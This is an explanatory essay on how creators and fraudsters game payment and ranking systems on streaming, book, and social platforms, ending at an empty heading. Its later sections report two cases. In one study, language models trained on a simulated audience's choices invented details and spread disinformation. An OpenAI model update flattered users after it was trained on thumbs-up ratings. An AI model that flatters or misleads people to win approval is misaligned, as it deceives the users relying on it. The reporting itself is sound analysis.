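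Many subscription services pay creators from a shared monthly pool, divided according to each creator's share of all plays or pages. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023) gives typical figures for music: a subscriber pays about $10 a month, about 70% of that goes to artists, and a play counts after 30 seconds.

Suppose 1,000 subscribers each pay $10 and play 300 songs a month. The pool is $7,000 for 300,000 plays, or 2.3 cents a play. A fraudster now opens one more account, pays the $10, and has it play the fraudster's own songs 20,000 times. The pool grows to $7,007 and the plays to 320,000, so the fraudster receives

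7,007 × 20,000/320,000 = $438

That is a profit of $428 on one account. The other artists together get $431 less than before, though their listeners have changed nothing.

A second rule, usually called user-centric, divides each subscriber's money only among the artists that subscriber played. The fraudster who paid $10 for the extra account can then get back at most $7. This protection depends on the fraudster paying the full fee. The table adds two other ways of getting an account, with invented costs, and again assumes 20,000 plays.

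| Source of the account | Cost | Profit, shared pool | Profit, user-centric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened and paid for by the fraudster | $10 | $428 | −$3 |
| Stolen from a subscriber who still plays 300 songs | $0 | $438 | $6.90 |
| Rented from a subscriber who stops using it | $3 | $435 | $4 |

A fraudster can still make money from stolen accounts under the user-centric rule, but needs about 63 of them to earn what a single stolen account earns from a shared pool.

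*Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) turns these ideas into two formal tests. A rule is fraud-proof if adding fake subscribers never brings an artist more than those subscribers' fees. It is bribery-proof if changing what existing subscribers play never brings in more than those subscribers' fees. The shared pool fails both tests and the user-centric rule passes both. But the second test assumes that a bribe costs a full fee, so it does not rule out a profit from the $3 rental in the table. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that detecting possible fraud under a shared pool is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

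Neither rule stops people from buying plays to make a song look popular. If those plays also raise the song's place in charts or recommendations, the buyer may consider the promotion worth a loss of $3 an account.

The rules also differ in their effects when the listeners are real fans. In 2014 the band Vulfpeck released *Sleepify*, an album of silent tracks, and asked fans to stream it while they slept. Because royalties came from a shared pool, those fans moved money away from artists whom other people had chosen to hear. The user-centric rule would have let each fan redirect only their own $7, much like a donation.

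### The case for keeping the pool

Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, defends the shared pool. In Yu's model, each fake account can play only so many songs before the service notices and removes the plays. An artist with hardly any real listeners gains from a first fake account only if its undetected plays exceed

average plays per real subscriber × (1 + ξ)

where ξ is the part of the account's cost that does not reach the pool, divided by the part that does. In the example ξ is 3/7, so the threshold is 429 plays. A service that removed every fake account above that level would make fraud unprofitable. But when the average is 300, many genuine subscribers probably play more than 429 songs, so the service would have to tell fakes from its keenest customers.

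Yu also proves that fake plays cannot multiply forever, because each one dilutes the value of all the rest. Even so, if accounts can play 20,000 songs undetected, Yu's formulas imply that a lone fraudster in the example would do best with about 171 accounts and would take 92% of the pool.

As a compromise, Yu proposes paying part of the money through the shared pool and the rest under the user-centric rule. If detection holds fake accounts to 600 plays, up to 43% of the money can go through the pool before fraud becomes profitable. At 20,000 plays the limit is below 1%, so nearly all the money would have to follow the user-centric rule.

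Spotify tried a different fix at the end of 2023, announcing that a track would need 1,000 streams in the past year to earn anything. Yu argues that a low threshold deters no one, since cheats would exceed it anyway, and that a slightly higher one makes them add fake plays to qualify. Yu's model doesn't account for the fact that a threshold can make fraudsters easier to spot by forcing them to concentrate plays on fewer songs.

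The choice of payment rule also affects how much different artists earn and whether a service is profitable. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, who favour the user-centric rule, cite an estimate by Meyn and colleagues that it would move nearly €170 million a year at Spotify, mostly from mainstream to niche genres. They also cite work by Alaei and colleagues showing that when the most popular artists attract the heaviest listeners, a service might be profitable only with the shared pool. In that case, the artists who would lose the most income from a change are also the ones the service most needs to keep.

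### The prosecution of Michael Smith

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran a fake-listening business from 2017 to 2024. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), quotes an October 2017 email in which he calculated his income. He had 1,040 accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day, and expected to earn half a cent per play, or $3,307 a day and $1.2 million a year.

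Each account would thus have earned about $3.18 a day. A $10 monthly subscription would have paid for itself in just over three days, and Smith cut the cost further by buying family plans. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. He registered them in false names, hid that they all ran from his home, and put $1.3 million of his royalties on debit cards to pay for them.

Smith found songs harder to get than accounts. He complained to a partner that a song with too many streams would be taken down, so he needed many songs with a few streams each. An AI music company began supplying them in 2018 and eventually provided hundreds of thousands. In one month of 2023, his accounts produced 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

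Spotify's later threshold might not have stopped him. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion streams since 2019. Even if he had used a million songs, each would have averaged 4,000 streams over about five years, though across several services.

One distributor warned him about a suspicious song in March 2018, and by October it planned to withdraw his releases after several complaints. A streaming platform accused him of fraud in March 2019. He denied wrongdoing each time, and the scheme ran for about five more years.

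Prosecutors charged him in September 2024, alleging that he had taken more than $10 million. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Curcio, *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case*, 2026). On 6 October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted nearly four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026).

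If 70% of the $1.3 million on Smith's cards reached the royalty pools, he put in about $0.9 million and took out $8 million. The difference came from other people's royalties, which weakens his lawyers' argument that the scheme had no real effect on any artist or songwriter. But so many artists shared the loss that few would have noticed it.

Smith was the first person convicted of streaming fraud in the United States. In March 2024, a Danish court had sentenced a man to 18 months for using bots to inflate the streams of 689 tracks, Music Business Worldwide reports. Ghosh and colleagues cite an estimate that streaming fraud costs the industry $300 million a year, about 1% of the $27.6 billion they give for music streaming revenue in 2023.

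### Kindle Unlimited: from short books to stuffed ones

Amazon's Kindle Unlimited, launched in 2014, lets subscribers read as many of its books as they like for a monthly fee. At first, Amazon paid an author from a common fund whenever a subscriber read 10% of a book. According to Overland, some authors responded with ten-page stories, which earned a full payment almost as soon as someone opened them.

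In July 2015 Amazon began paying by the page read, and the incentive reversed. Authors turned to book stuffing, which GeekWire defines as cramming an ebook with extra content that has little to do with its title. Axios' *How romance writers hijacked Amazon’s Kindle Unlimited* (2018) reports that a 3,000-page book could earn about $14 from one reader, or about half a cent a page. At that rate, a 300-page novel would have earned $1.40. A subscription then cost $9.99 a month, so an author could have bought one for a stranger, had that person page through one stuffed book, and still made a profit.

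Techdirt's *Amazon Alters Publishing Rules To Deter Kindle Unlimited Scammers* explains that Amazon could not verify that people were reading the pages it paid for. A link at the front of a book that jumped to the back could make Amazon count the pages in between, even if the reader had skipped them. Amazon changed its publishing rules in April 2016 to deter such tricks, but in July 2018 Axios still listed links among them, along with big fonts, wide spacing and recycled material.

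The Irish writer David Gaughran's *Kindle Unlimited* describes internet marketers who combined stuffing with click farms, fake reviews and plagiarism. He says Amazon ignored authors' reports until June 2018, when it acted after a campaign on social media and in the press. He was part of the community that lost money, so his account of Amazon's motives is partisan. Amazon later won an arbitration case against at least one offender. Jane Friedman's *Amazon Wins Arbitration against at Least One Bad Actor in Kindle Unlimited* points out that anyone who cheats to take more from a shared pool also cheats the other authors.

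Amazon changed the name of Kindle Unlimited to Kindle+ in October 2026 and enlarged its selection of audiobooks, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Amazon rebrands Kindle Unlimited to Kindle+*. Amazon still divides a monthly fund among authors by pages read or listened to. Under Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+*, an author earns only the first time a subscriber reads or listens to a page. Authors may not offer subscribers money, gifts, prizes or bonus content in return for reading.

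The first-reading rule blocks the method Smith used on music services. A bot can play one song thousands of times, but it can earn from a book only once, so a fraudster needs more books or more accounts. The rule does much less to prevent stuffing, because a page of filler still earns as much as a page of story if the reader turns it.

### X: paying for replies

In July 2023, X, then still called Twitter, began paying creators a share of the revenue from advertisements shown among the replies to their posts. Creators could therefore earn more by starting a quarrel or including a deliberate mistake for people to correct. Users called this reply farming. It resembles the comment bait on Facebook, except that the platform pays the creator.

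In October 2024 X announced that it would instead pay according to engagement from its paying subscribers. This made a fake audience more expensive, since each fake account now needed a subscription. But creators in the programme had to be subscribers themselves, so they could still help one another by replying at no extra cost, as real users had helped one another on Digg.

X has since tried to judge posts as well as count responses. In April 2026 it introduced a system to identify the original creator of a post and penalise accounts that copy it. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced in July that anyone who solicited engagement three or more times would lose their place in the programme. His example was a promise to follow everyone who replies. X's AI system, Grok, looks for violations, and X also refers offenders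 for possible suspension.

Bier also said X had found 1.5 million stolen posts in a single payment cycle. If someone reposts a video with a watermark or a new introduction, X now credits the paid views to the original uploader. This removes the income from copying without requiring X to delete the copies, though the copier can still gain followers.

The 1.5 million figure shows that copying was common, but not how much of it X catches. To work that out, one would need to know how many copies X missed and how many of the posts it flagged were original. A ban on asking for replies also covers only the crudest kind of farming, since a provocative post can draw replies without asking for them.

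### TikTok's four measures

TikTok's first payment scheme, the Creator Fund, was unpopular. Creators told Fortune (2023) that they received "mere pennies" for videos with hundreds of thousands of views, sometimes millions. Its present scheme pays only for videos longer than a minute and uses a formula with four main parts, set out in TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024):

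- **Originality**: whether the content is unique to the creator and shows the creator's own point of view or thinking.
- **Play duration**: watch time and finish rate, the latter being how often viewers reach the end.
- **Search value**: how well the video matches popular search terms.
- **Audience engagement**: likes, comments and shares.

The formula also rewards accounts whose audiences spend longer watching advertisements. To join, a creator must be at least 18 and have 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. The Blog Herald's *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program and YouTube's new watch-hour wall* (September 2026) still described the same four parts of the formula.

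Combining watch time with finish rate is a sensible defence against the padding and trimming that YouTube creators tried in 2012, because padding a video lowers its finish rate and trimming it lowers its watch time. The one-minute minimum weakens this defence, because it gives a creator with 50 seconds of material a strong reason to pad the video by eleven seconds.

Search value is easier to exploit. A creator can raise it by choosing a subject people already search for, and TikTok offers a tool for finding them. This helps viewers when good videos on the subject are scarce, but it also encourages many creators to cover the same subject. Rewarding originality might offset that, but TikTok does not explain how it measures originality or how much weight it gives each factor, so outsiders cannot tell whether an original video on an obscure subject would earn more than a routine one on a popular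 subject.

TikTok also counts only views that last at least five seconds and come from its main feed, For You, according to Passionfruit's *How Much Did A Creator With 55,000 Followers Make In A Week*. On one of the writer's videos, 15,500 of 25,000 views qualified. A creator who sends friends or bots straight to a video therefore earns nothing from those views, but fake accounts could still watch it in the feed.

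Entry requirements also give some protection, because a fraudster must build up each account before it can earn. In February 2027, YouTube will double one of its requirements for new applicants, from 4,000 to 8,000 hours of viewing in the past year. This makes a fake channel more expensive to establish, but it also makes the last few hours very valuable, since a channel with 7,900 hours needs only 100 more to start earning.

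### Is a purchase harder to fake than a click?

The fraud on music services works because a subscriber's plays can earn more than the subscription costs. If each play cost money, bots would be far less profitable. The main argument for ranking by purchases or revenue instead of clicks is that people are less likely to pay for something they don't want, and a fraudster has to spend money on every fake sale.

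But the fraudster often gets much of that money back. Suppose an author keeps 70% of the price of a $4 ebook and buys 500 copies. The purchase costs $2,000 and returns $1,400, so the author pays only the shop's $600 commission, which is in effect the cost of advertising the book. If the resulting place on a bestseller list brings 215 genuine sales, at $2.80 each, the author makes a profit.

In 2014 the Christian magazine *World* reported that Mars Hill Church in Seattle had paid at least $210,000 to have a firm called ResultSource get *Real Marriage*, by its pastor Mark Driscoll and his wife Grace, onto the *New York Times* bestseller list. The contract called for buying 11,000 copies, many through individual orders. The book reached first place on the newspaper's list of advice books in January 2012. The church acknowledged the arrangement and called it unwise.

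Buying copies at about $19 each was far more expensive than buying clicks, which supports the case for using purchases as a signal. That price would keep most authors from trying. It did not deter a buyer who had money and valued the title of bestseller for its own sake, and a list that ranks by a single week's sales lets such a buyer concentrate the spending in that week.

Inflating one count costs less when doing so also raises another. The tricks Gaughran describes in the Kindle store include mass gifting of books and rewards for buying them. A better sales rank could bring in subscribers who borrowed the book, and the pages they read earned money from the common fund. The author could recover the cost of the fake sales from royalties that would otherwise have gone to other writers.

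Even genuine revenue is an imperfect measure of worth. A buyer usually pays before reading the book or hearing the album, so a misleading cover can sell a book just as a misleading thumbnail can attract a click. Subtracting refunds from revenue can correct some of these mistakes. Ranking by money also gives more influence to people who can spend more, and one enthusiast who buys ten copies counts as much as ten ordinary readers. A shop can count each customer once, but that brings back the incentive to create fake customers, each of which costs the price of one copy.

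## Generated content and models trained to please audiences, 2023–2026

An AI company supplied Michael Smith with the hundreds of thousands of songs he needed to spread out his fake plays. Tools that generate text, images, music and video now let almost anyone produce material on that scale, and creators can use it to attract real viewers as well as fake plays. Developers also train AI models on what people approve of, and these models can start to flatter or mislead people even if nobody meant them to.

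### Search in place of craft

"AI slop" is the common name for careless, mass-produced AI content. MPR News (2025) quotes Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the news site 404 Media, as saying that its makers want "to basically win the algorithmic lottery". They post a great many items in the hope that a few take off, a method 404 Media calls a brute-force attack. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) compares it to trying every combination on a lock.

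Suppose a creator makes many videos that are all equally worth watching, and their scores vary by chance in a normal distribution. The best of 10 will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The creator can therefore get an exceptional score just by making more videos. Copies of the winner will do no better than the rest if it was merely lucky, but if its premise or opening shot raised its score, the creator can build the next thousand videos around that.

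The method is profitable only if each attempt is cheap. If, again using invented numbers, one video in a thousand earns $2,000 and the others earn nothing, the average video earns $2. That covers 50 cents of computing but not a day's work. Whether the method is worthwhile also depends on local wages. The Decoder cites the journalist Max Read, who observed that most makers of slop live in middle-income countries, such as India, Kenya and Brazil, where YouTube can pay more than the median wage.

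The most-viewed slop channel in Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* was India's Bandar Apna Dost, which shows a realistic monkey in human situations. By October 2025 it had 2.07 billion views from just over 500 videos, many of them variations on the same set-ups. Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, roughly estimated the channel's income at $4.25 million a year by assuming an average rate per view. A South Korean channel had almost as many views from only 140 videos, so a channel can succeed with relatively few videos. But Kapwing looked only at channels that were already trending, so we can't tell from its list how many others their makers had tried and abandoned.

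AI-generated news videos can also attract large audiences. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels with synthetic hosts, duplicated videos and synchronised posting. The channels imitated news reports and occasionally included invented events.

### How much of it reaches people

Estimates of how common AI content is vary widely, partly because they count different things. Kapwing counted the AI-generated videos among the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, on a new account, and did the same on TikTok for *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. Stanusch and colleagues searched TikTok for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland and checked the top 30 results by hand. The music service Deezer runs its own detector on new tracks, and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges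 on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports Deezer's figures. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million web pages for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*.

| Sample | Date | AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 YouTube Shorts, one new account | October 2025 | 21% | Kapwing |
| First 500 TikTok videos, one new account | May 2026 | 59% | Kapwing |
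| Top TikTok search results, 13 hashtags | June 2025 | About 25% | Stanusch and colleagues |
| New tracks sent to Deezer | April 2026 | 44% | Music In Africa |
| Streams on Deezer | April 2026 | 1–3% | Music In Africa |
| Web pages | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |

The 59% figure is the most striking but also one of the least reliable, because it comes from a single account with no viewing history and Kapwing's staff had to judge whether each video was slop. The TikTok and YouTube counts were also made seven months apart, so the gap between them may reflect the date as much as the platform. The share of slop also varies widely by subject. On TikTok's pages for popular tags, Kapwing classed 57% of children's videos as slop, but only 1.3% of fashion videos. Search Engine Journal cites a peer-reviewed study in which only 5.3% of more than 1,000 biomedical education videos on YouTube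 and TikTok could be identified as AI-generated. All these counts miss generated videos that look real.

Stanusch and colleagues studied search results rather than feeds because a feed depends heavily on what its user has already watched. Over 80% of the AI content they found on TikTok came from accounts that specialised in producing it automatically. They found far less AI content on Instagram, only 13 posts.

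The estimate for web pages has the best method, since Visokay and colleagues corrected it for the detectors' errors. But it includes text that people wrote and a model only edited, and it covers what is on the web, which may differ from what people read. The estimated share was 27.5% on the sites with the lowest PageRank and 11.6% on those with the highest.

Deezer identified about 85% of the streams of AI tracks as fraudulent. The rate for its whole catalogue was 8% in 2025, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. If these figures are right, AI tracks make up nearly half of new music, but real people playing them account for less than half a percent of all streams. Most other streams of AI tracks come from bots used to collect royalties. Video feeds may be more exposed to slop because the platform chooses what plays next, so viewers can see a great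 deal of it without looking for it.

### YouTube's response in 2026

YouTube encourages creators to use AI but also has to manage the low-quality videos that result. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, named "managing AI slop" as a priority in his annual letter, Fortune (2026) reported. He also said that over a million channels had used AI tools in December, according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026). Mohan has argued that the amount of AI in a video does not make it better or worse. YouTube has therefore mostly tried to identify bad videos, which is harder than identifying generated ones.

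*YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube terminated 16 channels in January 2026. Together they had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, or about 290 million views per channel. DFRLab published its findings on a fake-news network two months later.

On 17 March, YouTube began asking some viewers "does this feel like AI slop?", with answers from "not at all" to "extremely", according to Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop*. Notebookcheck found a second version of the question that referred to "low-quality AI". The answers could reveal videos that people watch but dislike. They are less reliable evidence of how a video was made, since viewers may miss a polished fake or mistake a clumsy human video for slop. Constantin reports a suspicion that Google will use the answers to train its own video models.

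In July, YouTube clarified which videos cannot earn advertising money. Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* lists three categories: generic and repetitive videos, "off-putting" or emotionally manipulative ones, and AI personas. The last covers AI characters who discuss sensitive subjects, according to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026), and the rules apply to channels that upload such material in bulk. Pal (2026), in *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps*, says the rules target content farming and do not ban AI in general.

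On 1 October, YouTube said it would change its ranking to "further prioritize original content" in Shorts and reduce the reach of videos re-uploaded "without adding anything of your own". Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, points out that the penalty applies to whole channels that mainly copy others. YouTube gave no threshold, no start date and no way for a channel to check its status, which makes the rule harder to game but also harder for honest creators to follow.

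The October change does little against generated video itself. YouTube warned creators against minor edits and "template-based changes", which would cover cropping or recolouring a clip. But someone who once stole a popular video can now generate a new one with the same plot, and no part of it will match the original. It is unclear whether YouTube would count the new video as original.

Constantin reports that creators who never appear on camera say the clean-up is hurting them too. They complain that YouTube's algorithm favours videos with a visible host and penalises faceless channels whose work is entirely human. YouTube's October guidance asks for commentary, distinctive editing or storytelling, none of which requires a face. But a classifier could learn to treat a voice over stock footage as a sign of slop, because so much slop uses that format. *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize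 AI-Generated Music* (Kotzer, 2026) links to a comparable mistake, for which YouTube apologised to a patient with the paralysing disease ALS, who speaks with an AI voice, and restored the patient's income. A visible host would also be a poor test of whether a person made the video, since the channels that DFRLab found had synthetic presenters.

Tom May, writing in Creative Bloq, thinks YouTube's business model explains why music services have gone further than it has. On a subscription service, every stream of an AI track takes money from a pool shared with other artists, whereas every extra video on YouTube gives the company another place to run an advertisement. He also objects that since 24 August YouTube has counted a view of a long video as soon as playback starts, which could inflate the view counts of videos that people abandon at once. His argument about the business model leaves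 out advertisers, who may not want to appear beside slop, and viewers, who may eventually leave. But it is consistent with a report by Kotzer on 5 December, citing *Variety*, that YouTube planned to bar AI-made music from the royalty pool of its Premium subscription, while still letting it earn money from advertisements if it met the usual rules on originality.

### Training a model on an audience's choices

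El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when a language model, rather than a person, learns what an audience likes. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 real products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

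The audience was simulated. For each item, the model wrote competing messages, and another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people with different biographies. Each "person" commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writer in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning teaches it to imitate the message that the majority chose, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback also teaches it to predict the audience's comments. For one item *a*, training with text feedback minimises

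−log π(*m* | *a*) − Σ log π(*t*ᵢ | *a*, messages)

where π is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, *m* is the winning message with its reasoning, and *t*ᵢ is the comment of audience member *i*. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term. Neither term refers to truth.

Each trained model then competed against its original version. In the table, "gain" is how far the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%, in percentage points. "False" is the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two tasks).

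| Model and training | Sales: gain | False | Elections: gain | False | Social: gain | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | – | 0.9% | – | 5.7% | – | 1.7% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 1.4% | 2.4 | 7.0% | 5.4 | 4.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 1.3% | 3.0 | 7.2% | 7.5 | 4.8% |
| Llama, original | – | 2.3% | – | 5.1% | – | 7.8% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.4% | 4.2 | 6.4% | 2.8 | 6.6% |
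| Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.6% | 4.9 | 6.4% | 2.4 | 5.5% |

El and Zou also checked the campaign statements for populist rhetoric and the posts for encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Including these measures, harm rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the model trained with text feedback wrote that 80 people had died. In another, a pitch for a watch case praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description never mentioned silicone.

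Invented details can become more common even if nobody deliberately rewards lying. Suppose that 2% of a model's pitches contain an invented detail, and that such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. About 2.4% of the winning pitches would then contain an invented detail. If the model learned to match the winners exactly and the process were repeated ten times, the share would reach about 11%.

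The measured effects are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Its best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose count rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. That is a clear effect, but disinformation from Llama fell in the same task. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two numbers come from different training methods. The 14% rise amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in a thousand, and the judge's results varied by more than that when it rated the original model's pitches three times. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

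The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they replaced the biographies with bare facts such as age, education and income, the trained models won at least as often on average. Populism rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18%, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

In a test with real people, participants shown pairs of sales pitches preferred those of the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the result with the simulated audience. This supports using the simulation to predict which pitch people find attractive, but it does not show that they would buy the product. El and Zou did not run a test with real people for votes or social posts. They acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish a fabrication, and that a simulated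 audience may prefer writing that resembles its own. Their simulated customers also made only one decision and never faced its consequences, whereas a real customer who finds that the case is not silicone can return it and avoid the seller.

When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini for the election task through OpenAI's paid service, OpenAI rejected it. They found no comparable safeguard against training a model to sell or to attract engagement.

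### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

A similar problem reached real users on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of the 27th. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

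OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models using a weighted combination of reward signals, much as a feed's value function combines predictions. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

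Suppose, with invented scores, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer wins as long as the thumbs signal makes up less than a third of the total weight; above that, the flattering answer does.

OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. The same update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and the company called its diagnosis an early assessment. There is stronger evidence that user approval was a poor guide. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. It also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, though none of these measured flattery. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this "the wrong call".

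The episode resembles Facebook's long test of a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait, which looked better after a month and worse after two years. It is also relevant to the case for trusted judges, because a few experienced people noticed a problem that a larger number of ratings had not revealed. However, their sense of the problem was vague, and they mostly complained about tone and style. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and let such concerns block a release even when the metrics are good.

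### People who game and models that learn

A creator who posts a thousand variants and copies the most popular is roughly doing a manual version of rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its highest-scoring outputs. Goodhart's law applies to both. Thumbs-up ratings may have been a fair guide to good answers until OpenAI trained a model to get more of them, just as links were a fair guide to good pages until people built link farms.

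People who fake content for money and models trained to please audiences need different remedies. Someone who fakes war reports knows they are fake and can stop when they no longer bring in money, so YouTube can hope to change that person's behaviour by withholding advertising revenue. A trained model will keep inventing details even if its owner loses money, so someone has to retrain it with a different reward or filter what it writes.

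Developers have more control over their models than platforms have over creators. YouTube can close 16 channels, but it cannot prevent the same people from opening more. OpenAI controlled both the model and the reward used to train it, so it could withdraw the faulty GPT-4o update in a day. But the fault affected everyone who used GPT-4o, whereas a creator's tricks affect only that creator's audience.

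The two problems occur together when a creator uses a model trained on content that has attracted attention. The creator could then spread false stories without asking for them or knowing they were false. Penalties could still work, because they would give the creator a reason to check the model's output before posting it.

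## Adding surveys and quality ratings to the score, 2019–2026

The update that added users' ratings to GPT-4o's reward produced a model that flattered people. Social platforms also add signals to their scores, hoping to make feeds better and harder to game. Many now combine predicted engagement with survey answers, controls such as "show less", and quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who is viewing it. Experiments with these signals have mostly found small improvements. Like the tests of chronological feeds, these experiments don't measure how creators would respond.

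### From a survey answer to a place in the feed

Like YouTube, other platforms use the few survey answers they get to predict how other users would answer. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), all of whom work at Meta, describe how they did this for the video feed of a large, unnamed platform.

A box appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones the user had skipped. It asked how likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like that one. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and trained a simple model to predict the answer for any user and any video. The model's inputs included the video's topic, the user's past behaviour and the platform's existing predictions of engagement. If *p* is the predicted chance of a favourable answer, the new score is

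score = old score + boost − penalty

Videos with *p* above 0.76 get a fixed boost, and those with *p* below 0.38 get a penalty that grows as *p* falls. Videos in between keep their old score because the model's predictions for them are too uncertain.

Other platforms add the predicted survey answer to the value function as another weighted term. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual posts in ranking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* calls the use of surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive", because answers are noisy and frequent questions annoy people. Both can be true, since a platform can use surveys but give them little weight.

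Surveys are harder to game than comment counts because a creator can ask followers to comment but cannot choose who gets surveyed. A random survey can also reach people who never click or comment, whereas clicks and comments come disproportionately from a small group of very active users.

### A correlation of 0.2

The predictions are weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, though some models did better. If both are normally distributed, using a prediction with that correlation to choose the higher-rated of two posts would be right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

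A weak prediction can still be useful to a feed that chooses from thousands of posts. Under the same assumption, the 1% of posts with the highest predicted answers would get actual answers about 0.53 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.67 if the predictions were perfect. The calculation also assumes that nobody has designed posts to score well with the model.

A model's accuracy varies with the subject, so one that works for posts about cats may fail for posts about politics. Platforms have also found that answers differ greatly between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales most people choose four or five, so one YouTube survey offered mainly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

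Platforms can also choose a survey question because of the answers it produces. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Answers to a question chosen this way may help justify demoting a post, but they add little independent evidence that the post is bad.

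Even so, predicted survey answers can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time," and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

### Do surveys bring people back?

Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Some of their other models did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence either way.

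Bakhshi and colleagues have since supplied some. They first tried to predict whether a user would return the next day. Knowing the user's answer to the researchers' question raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether a video was worth the user's time or matched the user's interests did not significantly improve accuracy. This comparison used real answers, but a platform has those for very few users, so the ranking had to use predicted answers. The researchers tested that ranking in a 14-day experiment.

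| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per user | +0.03% | ±0.026 |
| Likes | +0.17% | ±0.10 |
| Skipped videos | −0.19% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The gain in retention was three extra visits in 10,000, and the low end of the margin of error is close to zero. The fall in reports is much better established, which suggests that the model was good at spotting videos people disliked, even if removing them did little to bring people back within two weeks.

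Two weeks is also a short test, given that Facebook's feed with fewer quality penalties still looked better after a month. The October 2025 preprint of *Retentive Relevance* referred to long-term value and sustained retention, but the published version says the results do not establish longer-run effects. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that most platforms run no holdouts longer than a business quarter.

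The question is also about returning, which is what the platform wants people to do, but people return to some things they wish they could give up. A creator could also game the question by cutting one story into ten parts and ending each on a cliffhanger, which would give viewers a reason to come back without improving the story.

### Quality scores and user controls

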